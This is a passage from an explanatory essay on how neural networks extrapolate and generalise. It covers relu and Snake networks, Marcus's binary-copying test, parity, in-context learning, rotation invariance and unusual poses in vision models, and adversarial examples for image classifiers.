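These weights were chosen by hand, but training leads to the same behaviour. Any network of relu layers computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so a path that leads away from the data in a fixed direction eventually stays on one piece. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this last piece tends to begin close to the data. They proved that the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks idealised to have infinitely many units and infinitely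 small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

Many current networks replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged for both large negative and large positive inputs. That makes sense because a unit with a negative input weight is close to a straight line on the negative side and close to zero on the positive side.

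### When the continuation is right

Even when the true function is a straight line, a network's straight continuation is correct only if the training data meet a condition. Suppose the target is f(x) = x and every training input is positive. The network relu(x) fits all of them but gives 0 instead of −5 for an input of −5. Xu and colleagues proved, again in the idealised setting, that a relu network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. As few as two examples per dimension are enough, one on either side of the origin along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Forty such examples would therefore determine a linear function of 20 numbers at any distance from the data. When the researchers restricted some of the inputs to one sign, or held one of them constant, errors outside the training range became much larger.

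They suggest that the same condition explains some errors in image recognition. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, it lacks some combinations of features, and a network trained on it may extrapolate incorrectly to those combinations.

Extrapolating other functions requires different units. Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, extrapolated tanh when the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate the other target functions. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

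The most useful case concerns networks that operate on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The length of the shortest path from a starting point to a point u can be found by repeating one step:

distance(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [distance(v) + length of the link from v to u]

The minimum, unlike the addition, is not linear. A graph network that adds up messages from neighbouring points has to learn the minimum from examples, and what it learns goes wrong outside the training range. If a designer makes the network take the minimum instead of the sum, its trained layers only have to learn the addition. Xu and colleagues found that suitably designed networks predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and link lengths absent from training. The designer had to know which nonlinear step to build in, so the designer deserves part of the credit for the extrapolation.

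### Waves

In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on several functions, using inputs from −5 to 5. Beyond that range, the relu networks' outputs continued in straight lines and the tanh networks' outputs flattened to a constant. They proved that this happens at any depth, and also with other units that behave like relu or tanh for large inputs. Such networks therefore cannot follow even a simple sine wave indefinitely, however many cycles their training data contain.

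Their remedy was a new unit called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a

The Snake activation function rises overall but has ripples, whose frequency depends on a parameter a. It never falls, which makes it easier to train than a plain sine. A Snake network trained on sin(x) continued the wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any reasonably smooth periodic function over the whole number line. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

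*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks using the Snake activation function often pushed the frequency as high as possible instead of finding the right one. When training could also adjust *a*, Snake's frequency parameter, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

A change that helps a network extrapolate waves can make it worse at extrapolating other functions. In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), a small change to a network's architecture reduced its mean squared error on a sine wave outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082. The unmodified network did worse than always answering zero, which would give an error of 0.5 over a full cycle. But the same change raised the error on tanh from 0.0018 to 0.0076, which is still small but about four times the original.

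### Copying a binary number

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, made a related argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), long before deep learning became popular. He trained a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs to copy binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, and tested it on odd ones, it still put 0 in the last place, so 1111111111 became 1111111110. Changing the number of units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. When he gave people a five-digit version of the puzzle, they consistently copied the final 1.

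This result follows from the training equations. The change to a weight leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's value, so if the last input is always 0, its weights never change from their random starting values. Each output unit also has its own weights and error, so training nine outputs to copy their inputs does not train the tenth to do the same. The tenth is only ever trained to output 0.

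The test inputs in this experiment are as close to the training data as they can be without being in it. This closeness didn't help the network, because the one digit that differed was the one that mattered. Ten 1s differ from a training example only in that digit, and the network gives the answer that would be correct for that training example.

The failure also depends on how the number enters the network. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, pointed out that a network with one input unit for the whole number and one output unit does generalize copying. Like the one-weight model that learned to triple its input, it is right for any number. But such a network can represent little else. The experiment therefore shows that training did not produce copying with one unit per digit, not that networks cannot represent copying. The result also does not carry over directly to Transformers,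 which apply the same weights at every position in a text. Marcus nevertheless extended his conclusion to large language models in *Breaking news*, arguing that they generalize within the space of their training examples but have considerable trouble beyond it.

### Falling back on the average

With large inputs such as photographs, networks often make less extreme predictions outside the training range. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards one constant answer. This is roughly the answer that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. For a digit classifier with equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each digit.

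They trained networks on upright digits and tested them on a 6 rotated by increasing angles, and did the same with photographs of cars under increasing amounts of noise. They repeated the comparison across eight datasets, including one of text, using both image networks and Transformers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small second model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the constant. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

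The explanation lies in the formula for a layer, W · input + b. During training, the weights W learn to respond mainly to the few directions in which the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so less of it gets through each layer. By the last layers, the constants b largely determine the output, and Kang and colleagues found that the constants alone produce roughly the best single answer to give for every input.

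Falling back on a constant output for unfamiliar inputs can be useful. Researchers trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally likely classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. A network that falls back on this policy declines more often as its inputs become less like its training data.

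This is compatible with an earlier theorem by Hein and colleagues, which *Exactness at Inference* cites, that relu classifiers give arbitrarily confident predictions far from the data. The two results concern different kinds of distance. If every number in an input grows a millionfold, the outputs of a relu network grow too, and large outputs mean high confidence. But pixel brightness has a maximum, so a photograph is usually unfamiliar because it contains an unfamiliar pattern, not huge numbers.

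Either way, the prediction is usually a poor continuation of the function. Kang's result matters for P3 because it means the failure is milder and easier to detect.

### Parity

Parity is a harder test for methods that rely on nearby examples. The inputs are strings of d binary digits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. If the subset includes every position, changing any digit reverses the label, so a method that copies the label of an example one digit away will always be wrong.

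In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a ReLU network large enough to represent every such rule. The network learned more slowly as the strings got longer, and at about 30 digits it did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

They traced this to the gradient. With squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the secret rule is the correlation between the labels and the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights. There are 2^d possible rules, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes. By the same arithmetic as Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of the slopes with all the rules add up to at most G², the mean square size of the slopes. For a rule picked at random, this gives

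average squared signal ≤ G² / 2^d

With 30 digits, 2^d is more than a billion, and the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is true. The bound holds for any architecture, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks.

This does not prove that gradient training can never learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the rule from exact gradients on random inputs, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that a network could learn a random parity rule if its starting weights were carefully chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing which digits the rule uses. If it uses all of them, a suitable recurrent network, which reads the digits one at a time, can learn the task.

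The training and test strings for parity come from the same source, so the task does not require extrapolating beyond a range. It fits P3 because a method that relies on nearby examples would need to see a large part of the billion possible strings. But someone who knows that the rule is a parity can usually find it from a few more than 30 random examples by solving linear equations. The network lacks that knowledge, or a way of training that can use it.

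### Functions described in a prompt

Each of these networks learned one function during training. A language model given a few examples in a prompt, by contrast, has to work out the pattern while its weights stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a Transformer with 9.5 million weights on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of one function (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on), and the model had to predict the next output. The functions came from a mixture of families.

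The model did very well on functions from the families in its training mixture. In one experiment, half of the training functions were linear with 20 nonzero coefficients, and half were linear with only two. After 16 examples from a new function, the model predicted about as well as a model trained only on that function's family, which is close to the theoretical optimum. Models trained on only one family did badly on the other.

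The model's predictions became erratic on functions outside its training mixture. The researchers trained it on straight lines and on waves, then gave it examples of a function made by adding a line to a wave. If one component dominated, the predictions were reasonable. If both contributed substantially, the predictions bore little relation to the examples in the prompt. The model had learned lines and waves but not how to add them. It handled wave frequencies that were fairly rare in training but failed at extreme ones, which appeared in only about a hundred of a billion training sequences.

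Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how much of the function space the training data covers than on any general ability. Their model was tiny and was not trained on language. They also tried to train a version that used tokens, as language models do, but its loss did not fall much.

More recent work suggests that the coverage need not be complete. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on linear functions and varied how diverse those functions were. With little diversity, a model could learn in context only functions like those in its training data. Above a certain level of diversity, it switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions, including those left out of training. The researchers found similar switches in nonlinear problems. The earlier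 result still stands, because generalizing from some linear functions to all of them is easier than combining two families for the first time. But the new finding rules out the simplest version of P3 for tasks, in which a model handles only the kinds of function that its training data sample directly.

### Every continuation rests on an assumption

The main reply to all these failures is that no learner could avoid them in general. The values 0, 1 and 4 at inputs of 0, 1 and 2 fit x², but they also fit

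x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any c, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At 4, this formula gives 16 + 24c, which can be any number at all. With c = −1/4 it gives 10, the same as the two-unit network. Nothing in the three examples makes 16 right and 10 wrong.

More data from the same range does not solve the problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within about 0.007 of it between −π and π. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Models that receive their input as sines and cosines continue the wave, and models that receive it as powers of x continue the polynomial, even though their training losses are indistinguishable. The theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function applies only within a bounded region, so it does not guarantee correct extrapolation.

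Marcus accepted this point in 1998. A learner told that 2, 4, 6 and 8 map to themselves might map 7 to 7, or might conclude that odd numbers go to the even number below. He called his network's answer a perfectly reasonable induction, since the last binary digit had never been 1 in training. But he objected that people make a different induction. He cited an experiment by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) in which people continued linear, exponential and quadratic functions beyond the range they had practised on, while a neural network did not.

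People do not always generalize so freely, though. Marcus describes a study in which volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers adjusted their aim there, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance. In that task, people behaved much as networks do according to P3.

If every learner relies on prior assumptions to extrapolate, P3 is wrong as it stands. A relu network can learn a linear function from forty examples and be right at any distance from them, while Marcus's network was wrong on inputs that differed from its training data by one digit. The density of the training data and the distance from it matter less than whether the assumptions built into the network's units, inputs and training fit the function it has to learn.

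Still, a network's accuracy inside the training range is not evidence that it will be right outside it. Standard networks tend to continue a function as a straight line or a constant, which is correct for few functions. For most others, someone has to supply a better assumption, as Ziyin did with Snake and Xu with the minimum.

Alternatively, the network could learn its assumptions from other tasks, roughly as Yadlowsky's Transformer did when it recognised a wave from a few points. A version of P3 could then apply to families of tasks instead of single inputs, with training on many kinds of function as the equivalent of dense sampling. People may be similar, since a schoolchild who continues 0, 1, 4 with 9 has probably seen square numbers before.

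## Rotated images and unfamiliar poses

Rotation gives researchers a way to check whether a network can take an assumption from one set of examples and apply it to another. A classifier that gives an image the same label however it is turned is invariant to rotation, which means that

f(gx) = f(x)

for every image x and every rotation g, where gx is the rotated image. Under a related property, equivariance, the output turns along with the input, so that f(gx) = g f(x). A program that traces outlines should be equivariant, because the outline of a rotated chair is a rotated outline. Invariance is sometimes a mistake. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a digit reader that ignored half turns could not tell them apart.

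A network can become invariant to rotation in three ways. Its designer can build the symmetry into the architecture, its training data can include rotated copies of the images (data augmentation), or it can train on some objects at every angle and infer that rotation doesn't matter for others. Only this last way would show that the network had learned rotation as a rule. If the symmetry is built in, the rule comes from the designer. With augmentation, as P3 describes, the network may only be staying close to the rotated copies as additional training examples.

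### Building the symmetry in

The simplest construction averages a network's outputs over four quarter turns:

F(x) = ¼ [ f(x) + f(gx) + f(g²x) + f(g³x) ]

Here g is a quarter turn. Rotating x by a quarter turn only reorders the four terms, so F(gx) = F(x) for any weights and any image, however strange. Cohen and Welling built such symmetries into the layers themselves in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016).

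Ordinary convolutional networks, the standard design for images for many years, slide the same small filters over every position. If the image moves, the responses move with it, and their sum over all positions should stay the same, but in practice it often changes. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving or enlarging each photograph by a single pixel. In the worst cases, the network's top answer changed almost 30% of the time. Those cases used shrunken photographs in a black frame, which did not appear in the networks' training data. When they instead cropped the photographs as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the top answer changed between 5% and 14% of the time in VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

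Azulay and Weiss traced the problem to layers that save computation by skipping positions. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, and the layer keeps every second position. The filter responds to an eye on an even-numbered pixel but misses the same eye one pixel over. In one of the networks, the layers together keep one position in 60 in each direction, so the output is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 shifts. Blurring the responses before skipping positions helped only partly.

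### Adding rotated copies

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested larger changes in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tried a grid of 775 combinations on each test image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A single random combination lowered accuracy less, but could still reduce it by up to 30%.

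Training on randomly rotated and shifted images largely solved the problem on MNIST but helped only slightly on the two photograph collections. On ImageNet, a network trained this way reached 34% accuracy on the same worst-case test. Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 56% by training on the worst of ten random versions of each image and, at test time, taking a vote over the network's predictions for several slightly rotated copies.

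Augmentation does little for photographs, and Azulay and Weiss argue that this is because it produces only partial invariance, which holds for patterns similar to those in the training set, rather than full invariance, which holds for any pattern. Photographers tend to place and frame their subjects in similar ways, so a network that has learned to ignore shifts in typical photographs may not ignore them in an atypical one. It is less clear how far this applies to newer designs, although *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks are still not robust to small, realistic changes to an image.

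### Carrying rotation from one digit to another

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested the inference directly. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones of a single digit, such as the 5. A network that had learned rotation from the other nine digits should recognise an upright 5.

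A plain layered network, a convolutional network and a small vision Transformer all did considerably worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data did not help. The result averages over all ten choices of left-out digit, and two of those choices were unfair, since an upright 6 looks like an upside-down 9 that the network has learned to call 9. Those two cases can't account for the whole failure. Accuracy on the missing pose rose when the researchers used more angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

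Their explanation uses the kernel, the measure of similarity in Domingos's account of trained networks. In the idealised case of an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the network's prediction for a missing image depends only on its similarities to the training images and their similarities to one another. Suppose the images of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, alternate around a ring, and the similarity of two images depends only on how many steps apart they are. The error on one missing image is then

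error = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. Each measures how strongly the table responds to one frequency around the ring, and λ_N belongs to the pattern that flips sign at every step, as the labels do.

Suppose four images form a ring. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbours, which belong to the other class, and 0.25 to the opposite image, which belongs to its own class. The eigenvalues are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an error of 4/1.78 = 2.25. The prediction for a missing +1 image is therefore 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, which is the wrong class. If the similarity between neighbours drops to 0.1, the error falls to 0.88 and the prediction becomes +0.12, which is the right class by a small margin.

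This calculation doesn't use the fact that one image is a rotation of another. A missing image gets the right label if the classes are far enough apart, or if the angles are so closely spaced that the images around it are near-copies. As Perin and Deny increased the number of angles, the theory roughly predicted the accuracy of a normally trained network with two hidden layers. Accuracy rose gradually, without the jump one might expect if the network had suddenly learned the rule.

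Perin and Deny also tested a convolutional network that skips no positions and averages its responses over the whole image. As expected, it made no errors on missing shifts. It also did surprisingly well, though not perfectly, on missing rotations, where the theory fitted less closely. They suspect that small pieces of a digit look alike after rotation, but they have no full explanation.

This is some of the clearest evidence for P3, because the networks could have learned the rule from nine other digits but relied on closeness instead. The networks were small, though, and were trained only on labelled digits. A model also trained on text about rotation, or on videos of objects turning, has other sources for the rule.

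### Odd poses and a brief glimpse

Rotating a picture in its own plane keeps every part of it visible, but rotating an object in depth hides some parts and reveals others. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses of computer-generated 3D objects that make a classifier fail. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), their method could turn an object by any amount and used the classifier's weights to guide the search. Such a search can prove that these poses exist, but not how common they are. Abbas and Deny (2023) measured how common they are by testing 37 networks on random poses. The most robust network with public weights, a version of EfficientNet, still failed on 14.5% of the random poses.

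Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people a similar test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and in unusual poses, and asked viewers to choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. Some of the 24 volunteers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and others for 150. A flickering pattern meant to interrupt further processing followed each image. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit.

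| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, since the researchers chose nearly half of the unusual poses because EfficientNet had failed on them. On the poses EfficientNet got right, the five vision networks averaged 80%, still well below people's nearly perfect score.

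With no time limit, people took about two seconds to answer. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an odd pose requires some mental process that a 40-millisecond glimpse cuts short. The brain may be gathering more evidence from a noisy signal, or sending information back and forth between its visual areas, which other studies suggest begins after about 80 milliseconds. Jolicoeur (1985) found that people take longer to name a sketch the further it is turned, as if they were turning it back in their heads. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) offers what it calls the first mechanistic model of human mental rotation. The model reproduced both people's accuracy and the patterns of behaviour observed in virtual reality.

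A vision network, by contrast, does the same amount of computation on every image. Even so, networks make different mistakes from people who see an image only briefly. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its legs, while most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds got it right. The networks recognised jellyfish, but people struggled with them because they have the outline of a lampshade. The networks seemed to rely on details and the people on overall structure.

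The time comparison also has a weakness, because people with no time limit saw the two labels with the image and could check each label against it, whereas people who had only a glimpse learned the labels afterwards. Language models that accept images also receive the labels with the image, which may partly explain why most of them beat the pure vision networks. Long deliberation isn't strictly necessary, since Gemini scored close to humans even though the prompt called for an answer of one or two words.

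### Asking which way up a picture is

A network could recognise a chair at any angle and have no idea which way up it is. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested this second ability in language models that accept images. They turned photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked the models to pick the angle. A fully invariant system would have to guess and would score 25%, so the task calls for the opposite of invariance. The strongest models took it on 50 photographs:

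| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

The human scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers discarded any photograph that two or more of their three human judges got wrong, but the gap between humans and models is still wide. GPT-5 averaged 50% on the sideways photographs, which is what a model would get if it could tell that a picture was on its side but guessed which way it was turned. Asking the models to write out a chain of thought made little consistent difference.

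Further training did not fix the problem. Niu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on rotated copies of 1,000 other photographs. The model became good at spotting upside-down images, but its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees kept fluctuating, falling at one angle whenever it rose at the other.

A simple procedure outside the model worked better. The researchers gave GPT-4o each photograph in four versions, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took the most common result. For a photograph at 270 degrees, the version turned by an extra 90 degrees is upright, so the model answers 0, and 0 − 90 is equivalent to 270. The version turned by an extra 270 degrees is upside down, which the model also usually recognises, and 180 − 270 gives 270 again. GPT-4o's accuracy on photographs at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%.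 So the model could recognise enough orientations to solve the task, but the researchers had to supply the arithmetic.

Newer work finds a similar gap when a model has to predict the result of a rotation. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models what an image would show after a half turn, which changes 68 to 89, for example, without showing them the result. Many models could read both the original and the rotated image when shown them. But when they had to predict how rotated text would read, accuracy fell almost to zero, even for models that read the text well. Measurements inside one model showed its internal state moving towards the state it has when it reads the rotated image, but its final answer still reverted towards the original text. The model seems to have some grasp of the rotation rule but to fail to apply it fully because of the original text's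 influence.

*Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports that accuracy on a mental rotation task with a 90-degree turn ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. It also tested 180-degree turns on the same scenes. Someone with a general method for rotating things should tend to succeed or fail at both angles. The correlation between success at 90 and at 180 degrees was 0.39 for people and around 0.2 for most of the frontier models (1 would mean they always succeeded or failed at both). The lower correlation hints that the models handle the two angles more separately than people do, although such correlations also depend on how hard each task is.

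### More poses or a better rule?

A larger model trained on more data might do better with rotations because it has learned the symmetry or because it has seen more poses. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary Transformer with one whose architecture is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in three dimensions. Both had to predict the motion of colliding solid objects. With C as the amount of computation used in training, the best achievable losses followed

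ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

Over the tested range, from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, the equivariant model's loss was about half that of the ordinary model. The ordinary model needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss, because 13^0.268 is about 2. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the two curves meet at around 10^27 operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to show that the curves ever meet. The operation counts are also idealised, and real equivariant models may use hardware less efficiently.

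When the training set was small and the models trained on it for thousands of epochs, augmenting the data with randomly rotated copies let an ordinary Transformer perform as well as the equivariant one.

These results show the drawbacks of each approach, but they do not show what the ordinary model learned, because its test scenes came from the same source as its training scenes. Perin and Deny cite conflicting theoretical work. A 2023 paper by Moskalev and colleagues argues that networks trained on augmented data may lose their equivariance outside the training distribution. Two results from 2024 reach the opposite conclusion for large groups of networks whose outputs are combined, if the augmentation is perfect.

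Measurements of existing models don't show that size alone produces the symmetry. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that larger image networks were generally no more equivariant to changes in hue and brightness than smaller ones, and some were less so. It did not report the same comparison for rotation. In the comparison with people, a network trained on 3.6 billion images scored only 70% on unusual poses.

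Model size helped more on problems posed in words. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gave models text-only problems involving two to five steps of viewpoint rotation. Within the Qwen2.5 family, average accuracy rose from 42% with 7 billion weights to 60% with 14 billion and 73% with 32 billion. But the largest model's accuracy still fell from 89% on two-step problems to 62% on five-step ones. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, writing out its thinking first raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on two-step problems but lowered it from 56% to 39% on five-step ones. A model with a reliable rule for one rotation should be able to apply it five times, so these models seem to do better than guessing but lack a dependable procedure.

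Gemini's result on unusual poses is the best evidence that a general-purpose model can match people without a special architecture. But Ollikka and colleagues note that Gemini's training data may simply have been different. To test whether such a model had learned the rule, researchers would have to repeat the missing-digit experiment at full scale, keeping certain poses of certain objects out of the training data and then testing the model on those poses.

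## Adversarial examples

Deliberately chosen changes much smaller than a rotation can also make an image classifier fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong where a person would not.

To make "slightly" precise, researchers often set a limit ε on how far each pixel value may move:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, in steps of 1/255 for an ordinary image file. Other researchers limit the straight-line distance between the two images instead. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest alteration within the limit. Nobody can try every alteration, so most published figures measure accuracy under known attacks, and a better attack may lower them.

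The direction of a change to an image matters more than its size. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* compares two results for handwritten digits from one of the papers that first reported adversarial examples. Crafted changes, typically 0.063 per pixel, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while larger random noise, typically 0.1 per pixel, left it at 51%.

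### Many small changes in one sum

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way to make such images. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss. Their attack changes the pixels to raise it, in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, people can see the change but still read the digits easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

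Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this works because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every one that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction, and it moves by

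150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the attacker's changes alter those odds by a factor of more than 300, though no pixel value changes by more than the smallest step the file can store. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only about 0.015. An MNIST digit has only 784 numbers, so the attacker's changes would move the sum by just 0.03.

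The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor defence. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with added random noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%, and this method, known as adversarial training, remains the standard defence.

On this account, the fitted function is too linear, much like the ReLU networks that extrapolated a quadratic function as a straight line. But linear classifiers, which are far simpler than deep networks, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Unlike them, a deep network could represent a function that stays flat around each training example, though ordinary training does not require it to.

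*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The network is therefore not exactly linear around the image. However, a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise fairly steadily, so the explanation's arithmetic may hold approximately.

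### Leaving the surface

P1 suggests another explanation. If photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface, training examples constrain the network's behaviour on that surface but hardly constrain it just off the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasised how many directions lead off the surface. At the highest estimate of ImageNet's dimension, 43, more than 150,000 directions do.

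Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied adversarial attacks on images that lie on a surface they knew exactly. They made the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They then attacked a classifier and looked for the nearest point on the surface to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image off the surface at nearly a right angle.

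Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples that stay on the surface. These exist but were harder to find, and the changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, made sense to a person. When they increased the training set from 250 images towards 40,000, the classifier made fewer ordinary errors and on-surface attacks succeeded less often, but unrestricted attacks succeeded almost as often as before.

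This result fits P3 well, because more data of the same kind filled gaps along the surface but did not cover the space beside it. The result also confirms that P3 needs a measure of distance other than pixel distance, since a network can misclassify an adversarial image that is almost identical to a training photograph.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an explanation of how training produces this weakness in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. The images can be pictured as a flat sheet of paper floating in a room, with cats and guacamole scattered across it. The boundary between the two classes is a second, flexible sheet. Shamir and his co-authors argue that training pulls the boundary close to the paper, rather than standing it upright like a wall between the cats and the guacamole. Training then presses shallow dimples into the boundary,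 so that it passes just below each cat and just above each guacamole. A cat then needs to move only a tiny distance straight down to cross the boundary, even though every real picture of guacamole is far away.

They observed this process directly in spaces of two and three dimensions. For real images, they approximated the surface with autoencoders and compared adversarial changes with random ones. The first two columns below show the length of the whole change divided by the length of the part that runs along the surface. The last column shows how much larger an attack had to be when confined to the surface.

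| Images | Random change | Adversarial change | Attack confined to the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.6 times larger |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.2 times larger |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.7 times larger |

The figures support part of the model, since attackers can succeed with much smaller changes if they may leave the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument from the number of directions is enough to explain this, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to a low-dimensional surface. The figures give little support to the further claim that training makes the network especially steep in the directions leading off the surface. On two of the three datasets, adversarial changes pointed away from the surface less than random changes do. The surfaces were also rough approximations, and the one for ImageNet covered only goldfish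 and white sharks.

Inputs much farther from the surface can also produce confident answers. The same 2014 notes describe work by Nguyen and colleagues, who evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people. Networks labelled them as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence. These images are exceptions to the drift towards an average answer that Kang and colleagues found.

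### Small errors in many dimensions

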